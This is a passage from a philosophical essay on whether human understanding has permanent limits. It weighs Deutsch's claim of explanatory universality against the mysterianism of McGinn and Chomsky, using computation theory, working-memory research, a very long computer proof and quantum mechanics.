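Dennett's reply depends on people being able to ask the questions that matter, which Wolpert doubts. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand a question about physical reality or even conceive of asking one. He wonders whether understanding the world requires something else, as basic as asking questions, that people can't conceive of. If it does, people's lack of bafflement would be no more reassuring than the monkey's.

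Wolpert finds a hint of such a limit in the form of human mathematics. Every statement and proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, as in human language. He imagines proofs without this form, such as proofs with infinitely many steps, proofs whose steps form a continuous line instead of a sequence, and proofs that can't be put in any linear order. Some writers regard it as good luck that language can express the laws of physics, but Wolpert is suspicious of this luck. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also think it had just what it needed. Perhaps people find mathematics so effective because they notice only the part of reality that it can describe.

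Finite strings are less limiting than Wolpert suggests. The two-step proof about odd numbers is a few lines long and covers infinitely many cases. Mathematicians also study logics with infinitely long sentences. Wolpert acknowledges this, but replies that they do so in finite sentences, so they can only refer to such structures and can't grasp them directly. But that would only be a lack of imaginative understanding, as with Newton's gravity, and people could still have an accurate theory of such structures.

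The remaining possibility is a kind of understanding that people can't describe. Wolpert can't give an example, and he points out that his own essay is made of finite strings of symbols, so it may be incomplete in the way it describes. No one can use the possibility to explain a particular failure in science either, which was Deutsch's complaint about Rees. Wolpert accepts that it might look like a conspiracy theory, but he thinks it could have observable consequences. For example, events that seem random or arbitrary to people might be predictable to a mind with the missing abilities.

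He also suggests ways to find out. People might learn to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials, or they might design more intelligent successors, biological or artificial, and ask them. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years. But if the successors said that people were missing something and couldn't explain what it was, people would have to take their word for it, and it would be hard to tell a truth beyond human understanding from a bad explanation.

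### A world of nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel's thought experiment in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) avoids the difficulty that animals can't ask questions. Nagel imagines people whose mental age never rises above nine. They know a good deal about the world, and we could translate their language into part of ours, but he says they could never understand Maxwell's equations, general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If nobody else existed, these theories would be just as true, although nobody could think of them.

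One of the nine-year-olds might wonder whether there were things that he and others like him could never understand. He would be right, even if he couldn't give an example and his friends told him the idea made no sense. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position. We can imagine higher beings who understand things we can't. If those beings didn't exist, we still couldn't understand those things.

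If Nagel's story is coherent, a species can have language, ask questions, and still be closed to some truths, so language alone doesn't guarantee the ability to understand every answer. The story also explains why people's inability to name something beyond their understanding isn't good evidence that no such thing exists. But Nagel stipulates the limit, as McGinn does with the Humean mind, so the story doesn't show that adult humans have one.

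Deutsch could also question the stipulation. Real nine-year-olds ask why things happen, guess at explanations and reject some of them, so by his standards they are already universal explainers. Many later learn physics, and he would say that they have gained knowledge by then, not a new power to understand. If Nagel's people can do what real nine-year-olds do, and can live and keep notes for as long as they like, it is not obvious that Maxwell's equations are beyond them. They might be held back only by poor memory and slow learning, which wouldn't amount to cognitive closure.

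## Whether universal computation amounts to universal understanding

Deutsch holds that brains are universal computers, so their only hardware limits are speed and memory. He uses this to argue against the idea that aliens or machines might have a more powerful kind of brain. But he and McGinn disagree about what people can understand, and Deutsch's claim is only about which programs a brain can run.

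### Any program, with pencil and paper

Here are some instructions for changing a row of 1s and 0s:

1. Start at the right-hand end.
2. If the symbol there is 1, change it to 0, move one place to the left and repeat this step.
3. If the symbol is 0, or the row has run out, write 1 and stop.

Someone who starts with 1011 changes the last two 1s to 0s and then the 0 before them to a 1, which gives 1100. In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve. The instructions add one to any whole number.

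In 1936 Turing described imaginary machines that read and write one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. He showed that a single machine could do the work of all the others by reading a description of another machine and doing whatever that machine would do. *Computational universality* is the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Anyone who can follow simple rules has this ability if they have unlimited time and paper, because they can do what the single machine does by finding the right line in its table, changing a symbol and finding the next line.

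The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute anything computable. Nobody can prove it, because it gives an exact definition to an informal idea. But Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that the many new models of computation proposed over almost a century have all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

Deutsch regards universality as a fact about physics. He says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that aliens from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but these couldn't compute anything that ours can't, unless quantum theory is wrong. He adds that people misunderstand the universality of explanation because they don't even understand the universality of computation. He therefore treats them as separate ideas. The evidence for them is also very different, since mathematicians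 have proved that many definitions of computation agree, but there are no comparable results about explanation.

### Carrying out a program without understanding it

A child could turn 1011 into 1100 without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about language in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. His answers read like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

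Many critics replied that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese. But they agree with Searle that the man doesn't. Similarly, people with a complete listing of a program that used an alien concept could run the program by hand and get all its answers, but they could still be as ignorant of the concept as the man is of Chinese.

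Other critics object that Searle ignores how efficient the program would have to be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011). According to these critics, Searle's story leads readers to imagine something very simple, such as a table that lists a reply for every possible conversation. If a conversation can contain up to 10^20 bits, such a table is finite but far too big to fit in the observable universe. A program small enough to exist would need internal representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply interesting but does not say whether efficiency could make a program conscious.

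If these critics are right, a working rule book would contain something like the concepts of a Chinese speaker. The man still might not notice them, because each rule specifies only which shape to copy next. He might discover them by studying how the rules fit together, but that is different from following the rules.

### What universal hardware leaves open

When Deutsch talked to Patel, he made separate arguments about the brain's hardware and its software. The theory of computation supports only the hardware argument, and Deutsch doesn't say that carrying out a computation is the same as understanding it.

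Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably hold a human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to create a person in such deficient hardware. An ape has much less memory than a human, but he points out that people don't use all their knowledge at once. For example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano during the interview.

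If Deutsch is right about apes, a creature can have a brain that could support an understanding of quantum theory and still be unable to learn it because of the program the brain runs. Deutsch therefore has to show that the human program can reach every explanation. He can't show this by pointing out that human brains are universal computers, since ape brains would be too.

Chomsky could describe the science-forming capacity as part of this program. Deutsch told Patel that genes may supply some of a person's software, but that this doesn't make it unchangeable and "just means that it's there at the beginning". People do change how they think by learning, but a program that can change may still have a limited range. A phone's keyboard program could go on learning new words from its owner forever without ever learning to play chess. The phone can run a chess program because it is a universal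 computer, but its owner would have to install one.

If an alien's brain is a computer, people could carry out every step of its thinking with enough time and paper. Universality therefore rules out one kind of limit, where the alien understands more than we can because it does computations that are impossible for us. McGinn claims a different limit, that people's ways of forming concepts don't lead to certain concepts. Even on the same hardware, two programs can differ in which concepts they can form.

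Explanatory universality, the conjectured ability to understand any explanation, therefore needs its own argument. Deutsch bases his case for it on the jump to universality and on his claim that proposed limits are bad explanations, neither of which is a theorem about computers.

### Unlimited time and memory

Turing's machine has unlimited time and tape, but people have limited time and memory. Even some ordinary programs would take a person far longer than a lifetime to carry out by hand. A neural network that uses 100 billion adjustable values for each word it produces has to do at least 100 billion multiplications per word. Someone who did one multiplication a second, eight hours a day, would finish about 526 million in fifty years, so a single word would take about 190 such working lives.

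Deutsch accepts that people have practical limits. He told Patel that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks it is important to distinguish a shortage of time or memory from a limit on what can be computed at all, because otherwise we miss what computational universality is.

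Aaronson argues that how much time a computation takes matters to philosophy too. He is interested in gaps so large that he counts them as differences in kind. For example, reading a 400-page book is very different from reading every possible 400-page book, although both tasks are finite.

He measures difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. But if a method takes 2^*n* steps, adding one digit doubles the work. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2^*n* does.

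Gödel raised a question of this kind in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length by trying every string of symbols up to that length. For proofs of 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check them all. Gödel asked whether some method could avoid this search. This is now called the P versus NP problem. It remains open, though nearly all specialists expect that no such method exists.

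So saying that people can understand something in principle may mean very little. Chess is finite, so anyone who knows the rules could in principle work out whether White can always force a win, but that doesn't mean they know the answer. The same goes for a theory that people could understand only after 10^300 years of work.

However, a more capable learner would have the same difficulty with such problems. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to check, so a machine a million times faster could search for proofs only about 20 bits longer in the same time. Aaronson also stresses that the problems his field calls intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers. A problem that requires an exponential search is likely to be out of reach for both.

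The learner's speed gives it a much bigger advantage when the work grows in proportion to the length of the material, as it does in reading. If it reads a million times faster than a person, it can finish a text a million times longer in the same time. It might also discover an efficient method that people had missed, but then the question would be whether people could learn it.

### How many variables people can consider at once

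People may also struggle with an explanation because they have to consider too much of it at once. For example, suppose a fertiliser helps tomatoes grow in the sun but not in the shade. The fertiliser's effect depends on the light, so the two variables interact. If this difference appears only in clay soil, three variables interact, and if it appears only in clay soil in wet years, four do.

Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions like these. The participants were academics used to reading this type of data, according to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post about the experiment. The researchers chose interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller tasks. Someone who ignores the soil in the tomato example, for instance, will get the effect of the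 fertiliser wrong. The researchers also used fictitious variables because people usually simplify familiar problems by grouping things together, as Boing Boing's article of the same name (2005) explains. A baker, for example, thinks of "add all the eggs" as one step.

The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence also fell. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can process a structure with at most about four variables.

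*The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, gives a similar figure. It describes an underlying central store that holds only three to five meaningful items in young adults, although how much people can repeat depends on the task.

These results don't show that people can't understand a theory with more than four variables. Meteorologists use many more than that to explain the weather, but they don't think about all of them at once. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) had already proposed measuring mental capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process, rather than by the number of separate items, as Miller had. By this measure, someone could know thousands of facts about the weather and still be unable to think about five interacting variables in a single step. The experiment tested that single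 step, not what the same academics could have worked out over several years.

The right concept can also make a large interaction easy to understand. For example, a lamp might have five switches and be on whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of any four gives no information about whether the lamp is on. But anyone who can tell odd numbers from even ones can quickly understand the lamp and predict whether it is on by counting the switches that are up. Without the concept of an odd number, a person might have to memorise all 32 combinations of switches. With twenty switches there would be more than a million combinations, but the rule would be no longer.

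The lamp example partly supports both sides. It shows that people can get around a limit on working memory by finding a better concept, as Deutsch would expect. But it also shows that their success depends heavily on having that concept, and McGinn doubts that people can always get the concepts they need.

### Long explanations

The following measure, introduced in this report, helps separate limits of size from other limits. Let *L* be the length in words of the shortest *usable* explanation of a theory, meaning one that readers can follow with concepts they already have or that it teaches them. A zip file, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, is not usable, however short it is.

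Suppose people can work with explanations of up to *H* words, and a more capable learner with explanations of up to *M* words, where *M* is larger than *H*. If a theory takes *L* words to explain, both can understand it when *L* is no more than *H*, and neither can when *L* is greater than *M*. The dispute is only about theories for which *L* is greater than *H* but no greater than *M*.

Deutsch would say that *H* isn't fixed, because people can split a long explanation into parts and use writing or computers to keep track of them. This works well if the parts interact little. Šekrst and Skansi describe how a child might multiply 771 by 81. She multiplies 771 by 1 and by 8, writes a zero after the second answer, and adds the two results to get 62,451. For each small multiplication, she needs only a memorized times table and the digit carried from the previous column. She could multiply much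 longer numbers the same way without having to think about more at once.

Finding the factors of a number generally requires knowing all its digits. For example, 1,591 is 37 × 43, but 1,597 is prime, so someone who knew only the first three digits would have little idea what the factors were. Factoring is a calculation, not an explanation, but an explanation could have the same structure, so that readers couldn't properly understand any part without the details of all the others.

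Splitting an explanation into parts can reduce the number of connections a reader has to consider. A 1,000-page explanation has 499,500 pairs of pages, and if any page might depend on the details of any other, a careful reader has to consider all of them. Now suppose the explanation divides into ten chapters of 100 pages, and a reader needs only a summary of each chapter to understand the others. Each chapter has 4,950 pairs of pages, and there are 45 pairs of chapters, which makes 49,545 pairs in all. That is about a tenth as many, and the reader never needs the details of more than one chapter at a time. But if the summaries leave out details needed to understand other chapters, the reader has to go back to the full text, and splitting helps much less.

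Nobody has measured *H*. Halford's result doesn't supply it, because he measured how much people can consider at once, not how long an explanation they can master. The frame also assumes that *L* is the same for people and for the learner, which is false if McGinn is right about consciousness. The true theory might be short for a mind with the right concepts, while people had no usable explanation of any length. Splitting the theory into parts wouldn't help them, because their problem would be a missing concept rather than limited capacity. So defending Deutsch on length wouldn't answer McGinn's claim.

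### A proof that would take 15,000 lifetimes to read

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day will read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. This is a generous upper limit on what one person can read, and mathematicians have already produced a proof much longer than that.

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest (3² + 4² = 5²). The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so it can't be done for all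 of them.

A computer can check a successful division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second. Showing that no division of the first 7,825 works is much harder, because there are 2^7825 ways to divide them. Heule and his colleagues turned the problem into a list of logical conditions, such as "3, 4 and 5 are not all in the same group". They removed conditions that couldn't affect the answer, split the problem into a million cases, and used a program to show that every case led to a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processors. The program recorded its steps so that another program could check them, and the record came to almost 200 terabytes.

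At six bytes a word, 200 terabytes is about 33 trillion words, or roughly 15,000 lifetimes of reading. But the size depends heavily on the format. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how researchers recreated the proof and checked it with software they had formally verified. Their first version was 175 terabytes, and a more detailed version was 389.

| Version of the proof | Size | Reading lifetimes at six bytes a word |
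|---|---|---|
| Recreated proof, detailed format | 389 terabytes | 30,000 |
| Original proof | almost 200 terabytes | 15,000 |
| Original proof, compressed | 14 terabytes | 1,100 |
| Certificate for rebuilding the proof | 68 gigabytes | 5 |

The last two lifetimes are only nominal, because nobody can read a compressed file as text. The certificate lists how to divide the problem into cases, and a computer needs about 13,000 hours of processor time to rebuild the proof from it. Even if a person could read it in five lifetimes, they would still have to do all that reasoning. So we can't determine *L* from either the largest file or the smallest.

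The proof may not contain an explanation. Heule and his colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". But they did find part of the reason why the division fails at 7,825. In every successful division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go in either group.

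Anyone can follow this argument and see why 7,825 can't go in either group. But the only known explanation for why those four numbers are always grouped this way is that the computer ruled out every alternative.

A fact with a very long proof may still have a short explanation. Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. People see at once that this is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. But if somebody writes the problem as a list of logical conditions, the usual programs try one arrangement after another and take exponentially long. The record of their failed attempts would be enormous, even though *L* for the pigeon problem is one sentence.

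There may be a similarly short reason why the division fails at 7,825. Heule and his colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best anyone can do. They also conjecture that dividing the numbers into three or more groups must eventually fail too. They suggest this might be true even if each number of groups needed its own huge proof, and the proofs grew so quickly that no one could prove the general statement from the standard foundations of mathematics.

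If the theorem is true for no reason beyond the list of cases, its proof is not a counterexample to Deutsch. He says that people can understand every explanation, not that every truth has one. A more capable learner could check the list much faster than people, but it wouldn't have an explanation that they lacked. A counterexample based on length would have to be a real explanation that is too long for people to take in at once and whose parts interact too strongly for them to split it up.

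The Pythagorean proof, by contrast, splits into a million cases that different processors can work on at the same time. So 15,000 people could in principle share the reading and still not learn why 5,180 and 5,865 always belong to the same group.

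## Whether tools, notation and collaboration remove the limits

Weather forecasters predict rain using instruments, equations, computers and records kept by people they have never met. These are examples of *mind extensions*, which are things outside one brain that enlarge what it can think about. Boudry and colleagues think that believers in permanent limits overlook these extensions and describe what a single brain could do without help. They argue that mind extensions make it unlikely that science will ever reach a final limit, but unlike Deutsch, they don't claim that people can understand everything.

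### Bare and extended minds

People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can detect it with the right equipment. Whether they are closed to it therefore depends on whether the equipment counts. Boudry and his colleagues apply the same distinction to thinking, and ask whether a supposed limit applies to the brain alone or to the brain with its extensions.

Vlerick (2014) argues in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that McGinn ignores this distinction when he compares thinking to moving. McGinn wrote that people walk naturally, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly, but Vlerick points out that people fly in aeroplanes.

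Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors notice that humans have only dealt with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. But people with much the same biology have since developed theories of both. The story is a good warning against judging people's prospects by their brains alone. However, we can see the visitors' mistake only because physicists succeeded, so the story doesn't show that people will succeed with other problems.

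### What each extension adds

Writing mainly adds memory. Someone with a notebook can keep track of far more than seven unrelated items, and other people can read the notebook after its owner dies.

Notation lets people do by rule what they would otherwise have to think through. The Romans needed cumbersome methods to work out that XIX times XVII is CCCXXIII, but a child today can multiply 19 by 17 in a few lines. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch says that every notation makes some thoughts simpler than others, and so embodies a theory about which relationships between numbers are useful or interesting.

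Vlerick argues that even if people can't use some notations, they may still be able to represent the same things in another way. He imagines one creature that locates a point by its distances along two axes, and another that divides space into squares, then keeps dividing the square that contains the point into smaller ones. Each may be unable to think as the other does, yet both can locate any point as precisely as they like. So the fact that people have their own ways of representing the world isn't enough to establish closure. But the example doesn't show that those ways cover everything, because Vlerick chose two systems that both cover every point.

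Metaphors help people build new concepts from old ones. Ernest Rutherford pictured electrons orbiting the nucleus of an atom as planets orbit the sun. Orbits had once been hard to understand too, and Newton explained them by imagining a cannon on a high mountain that fires a ball so fast that it keeps falling towards the earth but never lands. Boudry and colleagues use this example to show that one metaphor can rest on another. Students still learn Rutherford's model and then study its failures, which prepares them for a better theory.

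However, metaphors alone aren't strong evidence against McGinn, because his principle of homogeneity already allows for concepts formed by analogy with familiar things. Concepts that physicists kept after dropping the metaphor, such as spin, are stronger evidence.

Instruments translate things people can't sense into things they can. Litmus paper, for example, shows acidity as a colour. Another person can do this too. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He still doesn't know what red looks like, but he can sort red things from the rest.

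People also share the work, within and across generations. In general relativity, for example, Einstein used geometry that earlier mathematicians had developed.

Vlerick expects McGinn to reply that all this adds processing power, whereas the mind-body problem requires a different way of thinking. He answers that extensions also change how people reason. Kant argued that people can think of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Einstein replaced that view with the help of mathematics and the work of earlier scientists. This is a good example of people escaping a way of thinking that had seemed unavoidable. But even with the mathematics, somebody still had to form the new concept, and McGinn doubts that people can always do that.

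### A shape nobody can picture

Notation lets us work out facts about shapes we can't picture, such as the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. We can label each corner of a square with two digits (00, 01, 10 or 11), one for its position along each direction. Adding a third digit gives the eight corners of a cube, and adding a fourth gives the sixteen corners of a tesseract, from 0000 to 1111.

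An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in exactly one digit. Each corner of a tesseract therefore has four edges. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. By Pythagoras's theorem, the longest diagonal of a tesseract with sides of length 1 is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 2.

| Shape (side 1) | Corners | Edges | Square faces | Longest diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
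| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | √2 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | √3 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 2 |

We can also use the labels to find less obvious results, such as the shape of the slice made by cutting the tesseract in half at right angles to the diagonal from 0000 to 1111. The cut passes through the six corners with two 1s in their labels, such as 0011 and 1010. Each is √2 from four of the others and 2 from the fifth. The corners of a regular octahedron, which looks like two pyramids joined at their square bases, have the same pattern of distances, so the slice is an octahedron.

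People can picture an octahedron. They can also draw the shadow of a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, as a small cube inside a larger one with the corners connected, but they can't picture a fourth direction at right angles to the other three. Boudry and colleagues therefore use the tesseract as an example of representational access without imaginative understanding.

It also shows that people can see why something is true without being able to picture it. The labels explain why a tesseract has 32 edges just as well as they explain why a cube has 12. This fits Deutsch's view, which requires only that people can explain things. But the tesseract is an easy case, because mathematicians defined it themselves by adding one digit to the description of a cube. Nobody knows of a comparable step from brain cells to experience.

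### Walls and swamps

McGinn's closure is a hard limit, which Boudry and his colleagues compare to a wall. They think science is more likely to meet soft limits, where each advance takes more resources and yields less. They compare this to wading into a swamp, where every step takes more effort but none is impossible. The physicist Max Planck similarly wrote that every advance makes the next task harder and the division of labour more necessary.

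Increasing difficulty can stop people almost as effectively as an absolute limit. If the first discovery took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the thirty-first would take more than a billion years, but it would take only 31 years if each discovery took one year longer than the last. How quickly discoveries get harder may therefore matter more in practice than whether there is an absolute limit, and Boudry and his colleagues don't estimate that rate.

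Deutsch expects better explanations to make understanding easier. In *The Fabric of Reality* he says that knowledge becomes harder to master as it covers more subjects, but easier as theories become deeper and replace several older ones. He thinks the effect of depth is slowly overtaking the effect of breadth, so that one person will come closer to being able to understand everything that anyone understands. For example, a medieval master builder needed many rules of thumb about particular kinds of wall, whereas a modern architect can use one theory for walls of any material and doesn't need longer training.

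Deutsch admits that new discoveries can open up whole subjects, and that much of medicine still consists of rules of thumb. His example is also about learning what others have discovered, whereas Planck was writing about making new discoveries. Architects can find their theory easier to use than the old rules even if the next theory in physics is much harder to discover.

### Who has to prove what

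Boudry and colleagues think people can keep inventing and combining extensions without any fixed end. They suggest that other animals' minds may be like adding machines, which can do only one kind of task, while human thinking can extend itself indefinitely, as a universal computer can run new programs. They therefore demand that the mysterians show, for every supposed mystery, that no possible combination of extensions, including those nobody has yet invented, would bring people any closer to a solution.

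This demand is hard to meet. Vlerick made much the same demand in 2014, but he also said that no one can predict what tools people will develop. If he is right, McGinn may be unable to meet the demand even if his thesis is true. The words "any closer" also make the demand too strong. McGinn could accept that brain scanners help people learn which brain states go with which experiences, and still deny that anyone will find out why.

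People can sometimes prove that a method will fail without trying every way of using it. They can construct infinitely many angles with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no sequence of steps with these tools, however long, divides an angle of 60 degrees into three equal parts. He could prove this because he knew exactly what each step could do. So, as Chomsky said about infinite sets, an endless supply of combinations doesn't guarantee that people can reach every result. However, Wantzel's proof applies only to a fixed set of tools, and people can add to theirs. Anyone who puts two marks on the ruler can divide the angle into three equal parts.

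McGinn would therefore need to find something that limits all future tools, and his principle of homogeneity is an attempt to do this. If the principle were true, better instruments wouldn't help, because they would only give people more physical observations. It is fair to ask this of McGinn because his claim is so definite. *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a Closer to Truth summary that McGinn verified in June 2026, still describes the link between mind and brain as "forever beyond human understanding".

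The demand is less fair to Chomsky, who doesn't claim to know which questions are mysteries. Someone can have good reason to think that a large book contains misprints without being able to find one.

Deutsch has a burden of proof too, because he says that people can understand every explanation. He would have to show that some combination of conjecture, criticism and tools leads to each one. Boudry and colleagues don't claim this, and they accept that people may never have an accurate theory of some parts of reality or fully comprehend some of the theories they do have.

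### What quantum mechanics shows

Quantum mechanics is a good test of how far tools, notation and collaboration can extend human understanding. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but it is hard to picture, and physicists disagree about what it means.

A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light that hits it and lets the rest through. Suppose a physicist sends photons, or particles of light, towards such a mirror one at a time. The two possible routes from this mirror meet at a second half-silvered mirror, which has a detector on each side. For each route to a detector, quantum theory gives a number called an *amplitude*, which can be negative. To find the probability that a photon reaches a particular detector, physicists add the amplitudes for the two routes to it and square the result.

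The physicist can arrange the equipment so that the amplitudes are ½ and ½ for detector A, and ½ and −½ for detector B. They add up to 1 for A and 0 for B, so every photon reaches A. If the physicist then blocks one route, only one amplitude is left for each detector, and the probability of a photon reaching B becomes (½)², or one in four. Blocking a route has let photons reach B when none did before, whereas closing one of two roads to a village wouldn't bring visitors if nobody had been arriving by either.

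Anyone can do this arithmetic, but saying what happens to the photon is much harder. Boudry and colleagues explain that physicists can make the same predictions without amplitudes by using *Wigner functions*, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. They say that physicists don't even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state.

Deutsch does try, using the many-worlds interpretation. It holds that the photon takes both routes, in different universes, and that what happens on one route affects the result on the other. According to Gizmodo, he compares physicists who deny this to the church of Galileo's day, which insisted that the sun goes round the earth.

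In *The Theory of Everything*, an extract from the same earlier book, Deutsch argues that even perfect predictions wouldn't be enough for understanding. He imagines an alien giving people an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain it. Engineers could use the oracle to learn that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and redesign it. This is a good argument that prediction isn't understanding. But quantum mechanics gives physicists much more than the oracle would. They can say which amplitudes cancel, and so how to change the equipment to make photons reach detector B. They understand at least that much without agreeing on whether other universes exist.

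Chomsky can treat quantum mechanics as another intelligible theory of a world that people can't conceive. He also told Moro that the properties of the mind that let people develop quantum theory may prevent them from doing something else. Such a limit is possible, but the success of quantum theory isn't evidence for it.

In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what the theory is about. He adds that people can get used to mysteries, "but they do not go away". In *How Mysterious?*, he says physics provides more or less intelligible theories but deals only with certain aspects of matter.

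Boudry and colleagues ask whether mysterians think people are cognitively closed to the quantum world. If people are closed to it, then closure is compatible with having an extremely accurate theory, and people might have an equally good theory of consciousness. If they are not, then being baffled by consciousness is poor evidence of closure, as Vlerick and Boudry argued. McGinn can answer that people understand how matter behaves but not what it is. He would then have to say what a theory of matter must add before he would accept that people understand it.

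Bafflement may also fade. Boudry and his colleagues quote Robert McCauley's observation that people once found it just as absurd that the earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists also develop intuitions about quantum mechanics. Beginners have to calculate even simple results, while experts often know roughly what to expect and sense when an answer is wrong. Comparisons with familiar waves help them. For example, a particle with a very definite position has no definite momentum, much as a very short click has no definite pitch. McGinn could say that the experts have merely become familiar with the mathematics. Their ability to predict results doesn't settle whether he is right, because it could come from that familiarity or from a grasp of what the mathematics describes.

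### Can a team understand what none of its members does?

Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how they found it, but Boudry and his colleagues say that the scientific community does. They follow Dennett, who calls this *distributed comprehension*. They report that he thinks people attribute understanding only to individuals because they admire the lone genius who has worked everything out.

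The opposite view is that a group can hold all the parts of an explanation without understanding it. Suppose a bridge collapses on a cold night. A metallurgist knows that its steel turns brittle below −10 °C, a meteorologist knows that the temperature fell to −15 °C, and an engineer knows that a heavy lorry would break a brittle beam. If the three never talk, they have all the facts between them but nobody knows why the bridge fell. If somebody puts their findings in one report, any reader can understand the explanation, though most will have to trust the metallurgist about the steel.

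In much of science, individuals seem to grasp the main explanation and rely on others for the details. Somebody then understands why the result holds, even if nobody could check all of it alone. It is harder to say whether anyone understands an explanation that nobody can summarise without losing something essential.

Dennett's side has a good reply, which is that a whole can understand what none of its parts understands. A brain understands things although no single brain cell does, and perhaps a well-organised team could likewise understand things that none of its members do. But if we count a team's understanding as its members' understanding, the claim that people can understand everything becomes too easy to defend. A chimpanzee in a laboratory full of physicists belongs to a group that understands quantum theory, but the chimpanzee still doesn't understand it. Similarly, a person who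 worked with a machine that used an alien concept would belong to a team that had the concept, even if the person never learned it.

Deutsch doesn't rely on the idea that understanding can be spread across people and tools. He wrote in *The Fabric of Reality* that the human mind was the only thing then known that could understand an explanation, and he expected one person to be able to understand more and more of what others had discovered. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a commenter similarly argues that Einstein's pencil helped him because the important results ended up in his head, where he could keep reasoning with them.

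### The same claim about the same minds

Deutsch's claim is about extended minds, because he allows people pencils, computers and as much time as they need. Boudry and his colleagues are only partly right to say that Chomsky and McGinn are talking about unaided minds. Chomsky's science-forming capacity is supposed to limit the theories scientists construct, and scientists use notation and instruments. McGinn considers what neuroscientists could infer from observing the brain, which they can hardly do without equipment.

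McGinn's definition of closure also makes the distinction less important than it seems, because it covers only what a mind could never reach. If people can invent and learn algebra, the concepts they reach through it were never closed to them.

Both sides can therefore answer the same question: is there a true explanation that no person could come to understand, whatever tools people invented and learned to use? Deutsch says there isn't. McGinn says there is, and that it explains consciousness. Chomsky thinks there probably are such explanations but doesn't claim to know which. Since tools can help with memory, calculation and the senses, the remaining dispute is about concepts that people might be unable to form even with tools.

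If an implant gave someone a new way of forming concepts, Deutsch could call it another extension, while McGinn could say that it had created a different kind of mind. They could still agree that the person needed the implant to understand a particular theory. They disagree about whether people without such an implant can reach every concept they need through guesswork, criticism, notation and metaphor. The extensions that have worked so far can't settle this, because each led to concepts that people turned out to be able to form.

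## What each view predicts about the concepts of a more capable learner

A more capable learner could provide evidence that past tools can't, because it may already use concepts that no human has formed, which people can then try to learn. Chomsky and McGinn weren't writing about neural networks when they set out their views, so we have to infer much of what those views predict.

### Minds with a different structure

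In his Vatican lecture, Chomsky suggests that "some differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people can't solve them. He attributes this possibility to a difference in structure rather than to greater ability. But a different structure doesn't guarantee new concepts. A pocket calculator is structured differently from a brain, yet it has no concepts that people lack. His view therefore implies that a superhuman network might use alien concepts, but not that it will. The network might also have mysteries of its own. If every structure brings limits, a network that plays Go better than any person might still be unable to learn something that every child learns.

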